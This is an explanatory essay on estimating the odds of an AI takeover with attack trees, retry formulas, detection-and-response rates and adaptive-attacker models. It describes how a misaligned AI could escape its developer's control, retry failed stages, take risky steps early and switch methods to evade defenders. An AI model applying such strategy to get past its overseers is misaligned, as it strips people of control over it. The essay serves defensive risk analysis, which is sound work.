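# Retries and re-planning in AI takeover: when failed stages are survivable and when detection stops the attempt

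## Attack trees and what they assume about failure

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which one or more AI systems take control of the world from humanity. Most of the literature concerns misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers did not intend and would reject. To take over, such a system would probably need to escape its developer's control, acquire money and machines to run on, and eventually gain enough power to overcome whoever resisted. Any of these steps could fail, so people who estimate the odds of a takeover often give each step a probability and multiply them, and the product of several middling probabilities is small.

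How much to trust that number depends on what happens after a step fails. The AI can retry the step if nobody notices the failure, but the plan ends if its developers notice and shut it down. Simple multiplication leaves out both possibilities. This omission is easiest to see in an attack tree, a diagram that security engineers use for plans with many steps.

### The tree and its two rules

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) is usually cited as the origin of the method. In its example, the root of the tree is the attacker's goal of opening a safe. The root branches into four ways to do this: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or arrange a faulty installation that makes it easy to open later. Any one of these is enough, so the root is an OR node. Overhearing the combination is an AND node because the attacker must both listen in on a conversation and get the owner to say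 the combination aloud. The branches keep dividing until they reach the leaves, which are steps the analyst sees no use in breaking down further.

The idea is somewhat older than the article. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, 2013) traces it to the "threat logic trees" that Weiss published in 1991, which closely resemble the fault trees of safety engineering, and traces the name "attack tree" to a 1998 paper by Salter and colleagues.

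An analyst assigns values to the leaves of the tree and works upwards. If the values are costs, an AND node's cost is the sum of its children's costs, and an OR node's cost is that of its cheapest child. In Schneier's example, the cheapest way to open a safe without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe. If the defender pays the person who knows the combination enough to raise the bribe to $80,000, the safe can still be opened without special equipment for $60,000, because threats are now cheaper than bribery.

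Probabilities need different rules. If the children of a node have chances of success p₁, p₂, … pₙ, and these are independent of one another, then:

- at an AND node, the chance of success is p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ
- at an OR node, it is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which is 1 minus the chance that every child fails

Independence is a restrictive assumption. Kordy and colleagues note that a simple pass from the leaves to the root works for cost or time, but probabilities of success need either extra assumptions, such as mutual independence of all the leaves, or another method.

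The OR rule also assumes that the attacker tries every available method. Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues point out in *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (2021) that this rule belongs to fault trees. In attack trees, they say, an OR node takes the highest value among its children, as if the attacker picked the single best method and stuck to it. With three methods at 0.5 each, that attacker has a 0.5 chance of success, while one who tries all three has a 0.875 chance. *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* (2023) covers an attacker who attempts both children of an OR node, which raises the chance of reaching the node but takes more resources. The higher figure is therefore right only for an attacker who has the resources for all the attempts and is still free to make them.

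### A takeover in five stages

Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) discusses a number of mechanisms by which an AI might gain power. Five of them can serve as the stages of a small tree:

1. break into outside computer systems
2. obtain enough computing power to run many copies
3. obtain money
4. take control of automated infrastructure, such as factories
5. acquire a destructive capacity that humans cannot withstand

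Suppose a takeover needs all five, though Carlsmith does not claim this. Each is then a required stage, meaning that the plan fails if the AI never completes it. Suppose too that the AI has a 0.5 chance at each stage. These chances are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. With one try per stage, the AI succeeds with probability 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

If the AI instead gets three independent tries at every stage, its chance of completing a given stage rises to 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875, and its chance of completing all five rises to 0.875⁵, or about 51%. That is about sixteen times its chance with one try per stage, with no change in the AI's skill or the length of the plan.

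The second figure depends on three assumptions. The first is that the tries are independent. Suppose instead that the 0.5 reflects doubt about the target, because half of all targets have a weakness that the AI will find at once and the other half have none. Second and third tries then add nothing, and the overall chance of success stays at 3%. The second assumption is that tries use up no time or money. This may be roughly true of guessing a password, but an attempt to take over a factory could take months and most of the AI's money. The third is that defenders don't react to failures. If the first failure at any stage always led them to end the whole campaign, meaning every attempt that serves this attacker's plan, the spare tries would be worthless. The AI would have to succeed on its first try at all five stages, and the chance of that is again 3%.

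A plain attack tree cannot represent a defender's reaction, and the formal theory shows why. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022) defines an attack on a static tree (one with only AND and OR nodes) as a set of elementary steps. A function then works up the tree to determine whether that set reaches the root, and the order of the steps makes no difference. Static trees are also "coherent", which means that adding a step to a successful attack never makes it fail.

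A burglar faces a house with an alarmed front door and an open window. In a static tree, trying the door as well as the window can do him no harm, but in reality trying the door first may bring the police before he reaches the window. Dynamic trees add a node whose children must succeed in a fixed order, but this still does not represent the defender's response. Some of the more than thirty related methods that Kordy and colleagues survey include defences and countermeasures, but the five-stage sum above includes neither.

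### Three things that people call "disjunctive"

Logicians call an "or" statement a disjunction, and writers on AI risk often describe takeover, or catastrophe in general, as disjunctive. They use the word to make at least three different claims.

It can mean that the attacker has many routes to the goal, as with the four ways into the safe. It can also mean that the attacker gets many attempts at one stage, whether by repeating a method or by changing it after a failure. Finally, it can mean that there are many scenarios in which the world goes wrong, involving different AI systems, developers and mistakes.

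Only the claim about attempts bears directly on what one AI can do after it has failed. Routes matter if they are still open at that point. Scenarios mostly do not matter here, because they describe possible futures rather than moves that one attacker can make in sequence.

Kaj Sotala's essays are mainly about scenarios. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, answers critics who say that the case for AI risk rests on a series of events that must all occur: the AI escapes, then grows powerful enough, then does so fast enough that nobody detects it. His reply is that there are several pathways, each sufficient by itself, and that people who want to control AI have to deal with all of them. For the step of gaining a decisive advantage over humanity he gives four:

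- computing hardware runs ahead of software, so that a new algorithm can at once run thousands or millions of AIs
- machines design ever faster machines
- AIs design ever cleverer AIs
- society hands over its functions to AI bit by bit

The four can overlap and contribute to one another. But an AI that has just tried and failed to become more intelligent cannot simply choose to have society hand over its functions instead.

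*Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) adds to the list, and parts of it do describe routes for a single attacker. An AI might escape by manipulating people or exploiting a technical weakness, and it might cause damage with biological weapons, cyberattacks or social manipulation.

One of his example scenarios looks like repeated attempts, but a different AI makes each one. Many developers build AIs of modest ability, and many of these AIs turn on humanity despite poor odds, each reasoning that a rival may otherwise take over first. Society contains them, though only after catastrophic damage. The chance that some AI eventually succeeds may rise with every new system, but that doesn't help an AI that people have already contained, and the next one may face defenders who have learned from the last attempt.

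Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, uses "disjunctive" in another setting. His *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022) starts from what humanity needs in order to survive artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. The state of the world has to allow a safe deployment, researchers have to solve the technical problem of alignment, and the organisation that builds AGI first has to behave well internally. He breaks each of these into further conditions. Because failure at any of several points could be fatal, he puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%, not counting deliberate misuse.

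This reverses the five-stage tree, so that humanity rather than the AI must succeed at every stage. If survival took five independent successes at 0.5 each, the chance of ruin would be 97%. Carlsmith's report instead treats catastrophe as the joint occurrence of six conditions, so each added condition can only lower the estimate, as the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* explains. The entry calls both kinds of model simplifications, since a disaster might occur if two conditions hold together or if a third holds alone. Much of the difference between the two estimates comes from whether survival or catastrophe requires every condition to hold. Soares's list omits the case that matters most for retries, in which a misaligned AI tries to take over and is beaten.

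### The multiple-stage fallacy and its converse

Soares had also warned against the "multiple-stage fallacy", which is dividing an outcome into many stages, giving each a moderate-looking probability, multiplying them, and treating the tiny product as a real estimate of how likely the outcome is.

Multiplying probabilities is valid, because the chance that A, B and C all happen is the chance of A, times the chance of B given A, times the chance of C given both. The mistakes are in the inputs. People may count a stage as required when the attacker could go around it. They may also estimate every stage slightly too low, which adds up to a large error. Five stages at 0.6 give about 8%, while five at 0.5 give about 3%.

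The subtlest mistake is to forget that each stage's chance of success is conditional on the earlier stages having succeeded. An AI's success at the first two stages suggests that it is rather capable or its defenders are rather weak, so the estimates for later stages should be higher. If the conditional chances for five stages are 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8, the chance of completing all five is about 13%.

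The opposite error inflates an estimate, either by overstating the chance of each route or by treating related routes as independent. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each of leading to disaster give a 65% chance that at least one does. If the true chance for each is 3%, the combined chance is 26%. If all ten depend on the same underlying fact, the combined chance can be as low as that of a single route.

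Soares raises a version of this objection to his own argument and accepts it. The problems on his list are correlated, so he cannot multiply the low chances of surviving each one and conclude that doom is near certain. He thinks humanity's general level of competence affects them all, so a world that solved one would be more likely to solve the rest. He concludes that the chance of survival is higher than the product, and that listing more problems can never push it below the chance that he is wrong about human competence. He remains pessimistic because he thinks that chance is small.

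The same floor applies to an estimate of takeover. If there is a 20% chance that an AI so outclasses its defenders that it would complete every stage, then dividing the plan into fifty stages cannot bring the estimate below 20%. However, correlation between several tries at one stage lowers the AI's chance of passing it. Both corrections could be applied to the 51% figure. The first would raise it and the second would lower it.

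### Noticing a failure and stopping the attacker

Each attempt also gives the defender a chance to detect the attacker. Bejtlich (2009), in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, starts with a familiar complaint in computer security, that an intruder needs to exploit only one victim to compromise an organisation. He adds that the intruder has a matching problem, because the defender needs to detect only one sign of the intruder's presence to begin a response. The further an intrusion spreads, the more likely someone is to notice it. In attack-tree terms, detection is also an OR node, and each further attempt adds children to it.

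But detection only begins a response. Schneier's *The Future of Incident Response* (2014) separates protection, detection and response, and describes response with a cycle that the US Air Force strategist John Boyd devised for fighter pilots: observe, orient, decide, act. An attacker can survive a failed attempt if the defenders' response breaks down at any of these steps. The attempt may be recorded in a log that nobody reads. An engineer may read the log and mistake the attempt for a software bug. Managers may understand what happened and hesitate, or the security team may lack access to the relevant machines.

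Blocking one attempt doesn't necessarily end an attacker's campaign. When a login page rejects a stolen password, the thief can try another. The stopping chance, h, is the probability that one attempt leads to the end of the whole campaign. If defenders notice half of all attempts, and their response ends the campaign one time in five, h is 0.1. Better monitoring could at most double it, to 0.2. A failure is survivable if the campaign can continue afterwards with a useful chance of success, so attackers can survive many failures that defenders notice. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* gives the extreme example of an AI with so many back-up copies that people could not destroy them all without a drastic step such as shutting down the internet.

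Carlsmith and Soares disagree more about response than about detection. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that misaligned systems will cause failures of growing severity, such as stealing money or seizing infrastructure, and that people will contain these failures and learn from them through product recalls, new laws and international agreements. He adds that this could fail, for instance if AI abilities grow too fast or careful developers lose ground to careless ones. Soares thinks it is wishful to hope that a warning shot (a visible failure or harmful act by an AI) would make people take the danger seriously. He points to the US government's handling of COVID-19, when the danger was in plain view.

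## How retries change the odds of a required stage

The five-stage takeover had a 3% chance of success with one try per stage and 51% with three, provided that no defender reacted to a failure. Computer scientists in Estonia have worked out how to calculate the odds when defenders do react. They were studying crime rather than AI, and wanted to know whether a rational criminal could expect to profit from attacking a given institution. Between 2006 and 2013 they gave the criminal in their models more and more freedom, but allowed retries only in the later models.

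### From one volley to unlimited retries

*Rational Choice of Security Measures via Multi-Parameter Attack Trees* (Buldas, Laud and colleagues, 2006) describes an attacker who weighs the prize against the cost of the attack, the chance of success and the penalty if he is caught. He attacks only if he expects to come out ahead. This is his only decision, so he cannot choose the order of his steps, repeat one that fails or withdraw halfway.

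A refinement from 2008 lets the attacker choose any set of steps, including spares in case others fail, but he must start them all at once. Its inventors soon called this unrealistic. In *Serial Model for Attack Tree Computations*, Jürgenson and Willemson give the example of a thief who wants to read a company's encrypted secrets. To get the file, he can bribe the system administrator or steal a backup. To get the password, he must both break into the system and install a keylogger, a program that records what people type. If the bribe works, he has no reason to steal the backup. If the break-in fails, he cannot get the password, and the other steps are wasted.

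In Jürgenson and Willemson's serial model, the thief fixes the order of his steps in advance, tries them one at a time, and skips any that can no longer affect the result. They prove that this never leaves him worse off than trying every step at once, and leaves him better off if every step costs something. His chance of success is the same in both models, so he gains only the money and risk he saves by skipping useless steps.

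Niitsoo (2010) relaxed the skipping rule, so the attacker drops a step whenever that raises his expected gain. But the order of steps was still fixed, and no single failure could end the attack. The researchers knew this was a simplification. In slides for a 2010 talk at the University of Luxembourg, Willemson, Jürgenson and Niitsoo call a failure "blocking" if it stops the whole attack, for instance because the attacker goes to prison, and they list the serial model as non-blocking.

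Ahto Buldas and Roman Stepanenko removed the fixed order of steps and added the possibility that the attacker goes to prison. Their paper, *Upper Bounds for Adversaries' Utility in Attack Trees*, appeared in *Decision and Game Theory for Security* (2012), edited by Grossklags and Walrand. Their attacker sees the result of each step before he chooses the next, and he may give up at any time. They allowed this because an institution that looks safe against a thief with a fixed plan might still be worth attacking for one who adapts. They then also let him repeat a failed step as often as he likes.

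### The chance of passing one stage

Each attempt in the game of Buldas and Stepanenko has three possible results:

- with probability p, it succeeds
- with probability q, it fails and the attacker carries on
- with probability 1 − p − q, the defenders catch him, he pays a penalty and the game is over

The stopping chance, h, is the probability of capture, so p, q and h add up to 1. A success that defenders spot in time to end the campaign counts towards h, because it doesn't help the attacker.

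Suppose he keeps trying until he either succeeds or gets caught. He might succeed on the first attempt, with probability p. He might fail harmlessly once and then succeed, with probability qp, or fail harmlessly twice and then succeed, with probability q²p, and so on. Adding these up gives

p + qp + q²p + … = p/(1 − q) = p/(p + h)

If the attacker keeps trying until he succeeds or is caught, his chance of passing the stage is p/(p + h), where p is the chance that an attempt succeeds and h is the chance that it gets him caught. Harmless failures don't affect the result, because each one puts him back where he was. If he is nine times as likely to succeed on an attempt as to be caught, he passes the stage nine times out of ten, however often he fails first.

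Lenin (2015), in *Reliable and Efficient Determination of the Likelihood of Rational Attacks*, a doctoral thesis at Tallinn University of Technology, states that a step the attacker can repeat forever is equivalent to a step he can try once, with a success chance of p/(1 − q) and a cost of C/(1 − q), where C is the cost of one attempt. An analyst can therefore replace each repeatable step in a tree with a one-try step and then apply the ordinary rules.

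### Five stages

If the attacker must pass five stages with the same p and h, and the attempts are independent, the chance of passing all five is (p/(p + h))⁵.

Take an AI that is bad at every stage, with p = 0.1. If it gets one try at each, its chance of completing the plan is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. With unlimited retries the answer depends almost entirely on h:

- at h = 0.01, it passes each stage with probability 0.91 and all five with probability 0.62
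- at h = 0.1, it passes each stage with probability 0.5 and all five with probability 0.031
- at h = 0.3, it passes each stage with probability 0.25 and all five with probability 0.001

The AI's skill and the length of the plan are the same in all three cases. With retries, the AI must still pass every stage, but it can fail at a stage and try again as long as it hasn't been stopped. A long chain of stages still protects the defender if h is large compared with p.

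Even when h is 0.3, retries raise the AI's overall chance about a hundredfold, from 0.00001 to 0.001. At each stage they multiply its chance of success by 1/(p + h), which is also the average number of attempts it makes there, about nine at h = 0.01 and two and a half at h = 0.3. A high stopping chance hurts the AI by leaving it fewer attempts.

Only the ratio of h to p matters, so an unskilled attacker can do as well as a skilled one if its failures are detected rarely enough. An AI with p = 0.01 and h = 0.001 also completes the five stages with probability 0.62, but it needs about 91 attempts per stage instead of nine. With one try per stage, its chance would be 1 in 10 billion.

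For the AI to succeed more often than not, (p/(p + h))⁵ must be greater than ½. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by p and rearranging gives (1 + h/p)⁵ < 2, so h/p must be below ⁵√2 − 1, or about 0.149. On any given attempt, the AI must be nearly seven times as likely to succeed as to be stopped. If p = 0.1, h must be under 1.5%.

For a plan with n stages, the highest stopping chance the attacker can tolerate is the nth root of 2, minus 1. This limit falls from 0.41 for two stages to 0.149 for five, 0.072 for ten and 0.035 for twenty. Doubling the number of stages roughly halves it.

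Buldas and Stepanenko allow for trees in which the attacker can repeat some steps but not others. At a one-shot stage, every failure ends the campaign, so q is zero and p/(p + h) equals p. If four of the AI's five stages have h = 0.01 and the fifth is one-shot, its overall chance of success drops from 0.62 to 0.07. Someone estimating the odds of a takeover might therefore do better to look for one-shot stages than to count the stages.

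### A limited number of tries

Nobody can retry for ever. If the attacker can afford only k attempts at a stage, the series stops after k terms and his chance of passing is

p/(p + h) × (1 − qᵏ)

The second factor is the chance that the matter is settled, one way or the other, within k attempts. For the AI with p = 0.1, the chances of completing all five stages are:

| Attempts allowed per stage | h = 0.01 | h = 0.1 | h = 0.3 |
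|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| 3 | 0.0014 | 0.0009 | 0.0003 |
| 10 | 0.096 | 0.018 | 0.0009 |
| 30 | 0.53 | 0.031 | 0.0010 |
| no limit | 0.62 | 0.031 | 0.0010 |

At h = 0.3, a defender gains almost nothing by limiting the AI to ten attempts, because the AI would rarely last that long anyway. At h = 0.01, the same limit cuts the AI's chance of success from 62% to about 10%. Making each attempt slow or expensive is therefore most useful where defenders are bad at catching the AI.

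In the earlier example, an AI has three tries at each stage and a 0.5 chance of success on each try. By the formula, a 10% risk of being stopped on each try lowers its chance of completing all five stages from 51% to 29%.

### Detection times response

As before, h is the chance of detecting an attempt times the chance of then responding effectively. Buldas and Stepanenko treat the two as a single event, capture.

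Suppose defenders detect one attempt in ten and respond effectively to one detection in five. Then h is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, and the AI with p = 0.1 completes its five stages with probability 0.40. Doubling either rate raises h to 0.04 and lowers the AI's chance to 0.19. Doubling both lowers its chance to 0.05.

A high value of one figure can't make up for a very low value of the other, since h can never be larger than the smaller of the two. If defenders noticed every attempt but responded effectively to only one detection in fifty, the AI would still have its 0.40 chance.

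The split also shows what a successful campaign would look like to defenders. With detection at 0.1 and response at 0.2, an AI that completes all five stages will on average have failed about 37 times. If the detections all fall on failed attempts, defenders will have noticed about three of those failures without stopping the campaign. A record of detected and apparently contained failures is therefore consistent with an attacker who is going to win as well as one who is going to lose. To tell them apart, defenders would need to know whether their responses removed the attacker or only blocked the attempt.

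All this assumes that each detection is independent of the others. In practice, an alarm at one stage may make defenders more alert at the next. An attacker's chance of success may also fall after each failure because the easy targets are gone.

### When the attacker quits

The Estonian models are about profit, so they include a decision that a table of probabilities leaves out. At every point the attacker compares the best available step with the option of giving up, which is worth zero. Write V for the prize, F for the penalty and C for the cost of one attempt. A single attempt at a one-stage plan is then worth pV − C − hF to him on average. With unlimited retries the plan is worth

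(pV − C − hF)/(p + h)

The numerator is the same in both cases, so retries change the size of the expected profit but not its sign. Being able to retry therefore doesn't make a step worth trying if a single attempt isn't. A step that is worth trying once is still worth trying after a harmless failure, because the attacker faces the same choice as before and can't recover the money already spent. Lenin describes the best strategy the same way, with the attacker repeating the chosen step until it succeeds or he is caught.

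In a chain of required stages, an attacker who was right to begin has no reason to stop after a success, because he then has fewer stages left. His main decision is therefore whether to begin. If attempts are free and the penalty for being caught equals the prize, he should begin only if his overall chance of success is better than even, which for five stages again requires h/p below 0.149. With p = 0.1, he would attack at h = 0.01, but at h = 0.1 he would attack only if the prize were at least 31 times the penalty.

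The defender can have this effect by raising h enough at one required stage. Buldas and Stepanenko prove that a set of required attacks is worth no more to the attacker than the least valuable of them would be if it earned the whole prize by itself. So if one required stage would be unprofitable even with the whole prize as its reward, the entire plan is unprofitable. With free attempts and a penalty equal to the prize, a single stage at p = 0.1 and h = 0.3 would be enough, since the attacker would be caught there three times out of four. This works only on attackers who know the odds and care about the penalty.

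### Which stage he attempts first

If the attacker can take his steps in any order, the order doesn't change his chance of completing them all. It does change the resources he can expect to use, because he uses resources on later steps only if he reaches them.

Let a and b be the expected costs of two steps, and s and t his chances of passing them. Starting with the first step costs him a + sb on average, and starting with the second costs b + ta. The first order is cheaper when a/(1 − s) is less than b/(1 − t), so he should start with the step that has the lowest ratio of expected cost to chance of not passing. With unlimited retries, a step's expected cost is C/(p + h) and the chance of not passing it is h/(p + h), so the ratio is C/h. Including the penalty adds F to each step's ratio, so the order doesn't change if the penalty is always the same.

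He should therefore begin with the steps that are cheap relative to their chance of ending the attempt. Suppose he needs to steal a password and set up a front company, with p = 0.1 for both. Each try at the password costs $1,000, with h = 0.1, and each try at the company costs $10,000, with h = 0.01. If he starts with the password, he can expect to spend about $50,000 in total. If he starts with the company, he can expect to spend about $95,000, because about half the time he will pay for a company and then be caught trying to steal the password. His chance of managing both is 45% in either order.

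An AI could apply this rule only to stages it can reorder. For example, it can't run copies of itself on computers it hasn't yet broken into. When it can choose the order, the rule favours taking risky, low-effort steps early, before it has put much work into the attempt. Defenders who ignore early, amateurish-looking attempts may therefore miss their best chance to end the campaign.

### How far to trust the model

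Lenin's thesis builds on the 2012 model but criticizes its assumption that an attacker can retry forever. This would require infinite money and time, which he calls "supernatural abilities". The calculations above support his criticism. An AI that completes five stages at p = 0.1 and h = 0.01 makes about 45 attempts on average. If each attempt takes a month, the campaign lasts nearly four years.

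He also objects that the risk of detection grows as an attacker keeps trying, so a real attacker would eventually withdraw. The model partly accounts for this, because the risk accumulates even when h is constant, so 45 attempts at h = 0.01 carry a combined detection risk of 36%. But it leaves out the possibility that h rises as defenders learn what to look for.

His other main complaint is that capture always ends the game, when a real attacker may carry on after being detected and still profit. This rule makes the attacker too weak, the opposite of the error caused by giving him infinite money and time. Buldas and Lenin (2013), in *New Efficient Utility Upper Bounds for the Fully Adaptive Model of Attack Trees*, changed the rule so that an attacker who is caught pays his penalty and continues playing.

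In that version only expense can stop the attacker, so h is zero. He eventually gets through any stage that has some chance of success, and a longer chain only costs him more. Five stages at p = 0.1 take 50 attempts on average. In one passage Lenin describes the 2012 model the same way, with certain success at a cost of C/p, but that is true only if h is zero. Lenin's own conversion gives a chance of success of p/(1 − q), which is less than 1 whenever the defenders have any chance of catching the attacker.

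Lenin keeps this unrealistic attacker because any error is then on the safe side: if even an attacker with endless money cannot profit, no real one can. He compares this to civil engineering, where it is enough to find a stress that a building will certainly withstand, without calculating the exact stress at which it would break. The calculation is also far easier. Working out the exact best strategy for an attacker who adapts but can't retry takes time that grows with the factorial of the number of steps, which is impractical for a large tree. Lenin admits that his simplification may lead institutions to spend more on security than they need to.

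This is a good defence of the 2013 model. It is weaker for the 2012 model, which is a safe upper bound only if capture ends the campaign or the analyst raises the penalty to include what the attacker could still have earned after capture. The defence also addresses only whether an attack is profitable, not how likely a takeover is to succeed. Lenin shows that for a single step, limiting the budget never changes whether an attack is profitable, as long as the attacker has the budget for at least one try. But the limit can greatly reduce the chance of success. In the table above, cutting the AI from unlimited attempts to three lowers its chance at h = 0.01 from 62% to about 0.1%.

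For takeover estimates, a low result from p/(p + h) is therefore more informative than a high one. If the stages really are required and the values of p and h are sound, limits on time and money can only lower the chance of success. A result such as 0.62 applies to an attacker with unlimited time and money, and a real attacker may have much less of both.

The value of h is the hardest to get right, because catching an AI doesn't necessarily end its attempt the way imprisoning a thief does. If a developer catches an AI stealing a password and shuts down that copy, the campaign ends only if no other copy is still working on the same plan. If one is, the event belongs in q with the other survivable failures, and an analyst who counts it in h will underestimate the AI's chances at every stage.

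## Switching methods after a failure

The formula p/(p + h) assumes that an attacker's tenth try at a stage is no less likely to work than his first. This is true of few real defences. Many login pages block an account after several wrong passwords, so an attacker who still wants to get in has to find another way, such as sending an employee a forged email or looking for a flaw in the page itself. Substitution, which means trying a different method at the same stage after a failure, lets an attacker get past a limit on retries.

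In the Estonian models, finding the best strategy for an attacker who adapts was impractical in large trees. A 2026 model makes it practical for many networks and allows for methods that work less well after each failure.

### An attacker who can change route

*Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (Tan, Chin and Ling, 2026) describes a network of security controls, such as firewalls and password checks. Some controls stand one behind another, so the attacker must break them in order. Others are alternatives, and breaking any one of them is enough. The controls he can try at a given moment make up the "frontier". When he breaks one, its alternatives leave the frontier and whatever lies behind it becomes available.

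A failure at a control never raises the attacker's chance of success there and may lower it. After a set number of failures, the control locks him out permanently. He sees the result of each attempt before choosing the next, so he can leave one control, try another and come back later. Security researchers call this pivoting.

Tan and colleagues trace one run through a small network with two routes. The attacker fails twice at the first control on one route and switches to the other, where he gets through on his second try. Behind it he finds two alternative controls and fails once at each. He goes back to the first route, fails a third time and is permanently locked out of it. He then breaks one of the two alternatives and the last control, each on his second try. Seven of his ten attempts fail, but he still reaches the target.

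Success at time T is worth e^(−λT), where λ sets how fast the value falls with time, and never succeeding is worth nothing. In a footnote, Tan and colleagues remark that the time an attempt takes can also represent the rate at which defenders detect the attacker and end the whole run. On that reading, e^(−λT) is the chance that defenders have not stopped him by time T, and the value of a strategy is the chance that he reaches the target before they stop him. The chance h that they stop him during an attempt of length ℓ is then 1 − e^(−λℓ).

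### Scoring the open options

A full strategy must cover every possible sequence of results, so even a modest network allows an enormous number of strategies. The attacker can avoid comparing them all by using the Gittins index, named after J. C. Gittins, who published the general result in 1979. The index gives each open option a score that doesn't depend on the other options, and the attacker tries the option with the highest score.

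*The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) explains it with a puzzle about boxes. A player already has a prize of 10. He may open either or both of two boxes for a fee of 1 each, but he can keep only one prize. Box 1 contains 14 with probability ½ and otherwise nothing. Box 2 contains 18 with probability ⅕ and otherwise nothing.

He should open box 2 first, even though it is less likely to hold a prize, because he can still open box 1 if box 2 is empty. Starting with box 2 earns him 11.4 on average, and starting with box 1 earns him 11.3. If he could open only one box, he should choose box 1, which improves his position by 1 on average, against 0.6 for box 2. The index gives the correct order when he can open both. A box's index is the prize in hand at which opening the box would stop being worthwhile. It is 12 for box 1, because ½ × (14 − 12) equals the fee, and 13 for box 2, because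 ⅕ × (18 − 13) equals the fee.

For an attacker, the index of a control is the value that his other options would need to have before he gave up on it. Write β for e^(−λℓ), the chance that nobody stops him during an attempt. The index of the last control before the target is

βp/(1 − β(1 − p))

This is the same formula as for unlimited retries, since βp is the chance that an attempt succeeds and β(1 − p) is the chance that it fails harmlessly. Here, though, p is his current chance at that control. Each failure can lower p, and therefore the index, and he switches when another open control has a higher index.

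Tan and colleagues prove that always trying the control with the highest index is an optimal strategy in any network built from sequences and alternatives. A control's index depends only on how often the attacker has failed there and on what lies behind it. Their program calculated all the indices for each test network in under 15 seconds, while a standard solver did not finish any of them in 15 minutes.

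The proof doesn't cover networks where the attacker must complete several branches but can work on them in any order. The paper shows that adding such branches makes the problem NP-hard, so no known method is both fast and exact in every case. A takeover that needs both money and computing power has this form if neither depends on the other. The index is therefore more useful for choosing among methods within one stage than for planning a whole takeover.

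### One gate and twenty chances

Another of their examples shows how much a shared first step can be worth. The attacker has two routes, and λ is 1. The safe route has one control, which the attacker always breaks in 2.5 units of time, so the route is worth e^(−2.5), or 0.0821. The other route begins with a gate that always opens and takes 1 unit. The gate leads to twenty controls, and breaking any one of them reaches the target. Each control can be tried only once, and each attempt takes 0.1 units and succeeds with probability 0.1.

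If he opens the gate, the probability that he first succeeds at the i-th control is 0.9^(i−1) × 0.1, and he does so at time 1 + 0.1i. Multiplying each probability by the value of succeeding at that time and adding up all twenty results gives 0.1764. If all twenty controls fail, which has a 12% chance, he can go back to the safe route and reach the target at time 5.5. This adds 0.0005, for a total of 0.1769, more than twice the value of the safe route.

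An analyst could miss this by drawing twenty separate routes, each with its own copy of the gate, which mistakenly counts the gate again for every route. Each of these routes has a value of only 0.1 × e^(−1.1), or about 0.033, so the safe route looks best however many there are. Three controls behind a single gate would be enough to make the gated route the better choice, with a value of 0.099.

With the same numbers, a defender gains more by slowing the attacker at the gate than by removing one of the twenty controls. Removing one control lowers the attacker's value only from 0.1769 to 0.1763. Doubling the time needed at the gate makes that route worth less than the safe one, which cuts his value to 0.0821. If an AI's attempts to escape its developer's control all begin with access to one internal network, protecting that network would probably do more good than blocking the later methods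 one by one.

### Defences planned against a simple attacker

*Security Games with Layered Defenses* (Ling, Černý and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from an overlapping group, measured the harm done by ignoring an attacker's ability to adapt well. It studied networks of separate routes with no shared gates, where the defender has a fixed amount of delay to spread over the controls. It compared plans made against the best possible attacker with plans made against a "greedy" one, who always picks the control most likely to give way on the next attempt, after allowing for the time it takes.

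In one setting, the network had eight routes with three controls each, and every control locked the attacker out after four failures. A defender who planned against a greedy attacker would expect the attacker to achieve a value of 0.16, but the best attacker achieved 0.70 against the same defence. When the defender planned against the best attacker instead, that attacker achieved 0.39.

In all fifteen settings in the main table, the best attacker did between 1.2 and 2.6 times as well against the defence planned for a greedy attacker. One likely reason is that a greedy attacker judges a route by its next step. A defender can deter a greedy attacker with a slow control at the entrance and leave the rest of the route almost undefended, but a patient attacker will accept the delay.

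Ling and colleagues drew the strengths of the controls at random, so these gaps may be larger or smaller in real networks. They also say they may not have found the best defence against a greedy attacker. Their firmer result is a proof that a defence designed for a greedy attacker can do arbitrarily badly against a better one. For the same reason, defenders who test their systems against an AI that gives up easily, or that always takes the most obvious next step, could overestimate their safety.

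### Why later tries are worth less

Both papers assume that the chance of success never rises after a failure, and Ling and colleagues say this is true of most real controls. Lockouts and growing delays are part of the reason. But even when a control doesn't change, a failure is evidence that the method can't work on it.

Suppose a stage has a 50% chance of being impossible for the attacker, and otherwise gives way with probability 0.2 on each try. Bayes' rule gives the chance that it is possible after k failures as 0.8ᵏ/(1 + 0.8ᵏ):

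| Failures so far | Chance that the stage is possible | Chance that the next try works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 1 | 44% | 8.9% |
| 5 | 25% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 9.7% | 1.9% |
| 20 | 1.1% | 0.2% |

The attacker has a 45% chance of passing within ten tries, and no number of tries can raise that above 50%. Someone who knew only that first tries work 10% of the time, and treated later tries as independent, would estimate the chance of passing within ten tries at 65%. If all five stages of a takeover had the same 50% limit and were independent of one another, unlimited retries could not raise the whole plan's chance of success above about 3%.

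In a less extreme case, the chance of success per try is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The first try then works half the time, but after k failures the next try works with probability 1/(k + 2), one of the patterns that Ling and colleagues tested. With up to three tries per stage, the attacker has a 75% chance of passing one stage and a 24% chance of passing five. The chance of passing five was 51% in the first five-stage example, where the tries were independent, and 3% where extra tries added nothing.

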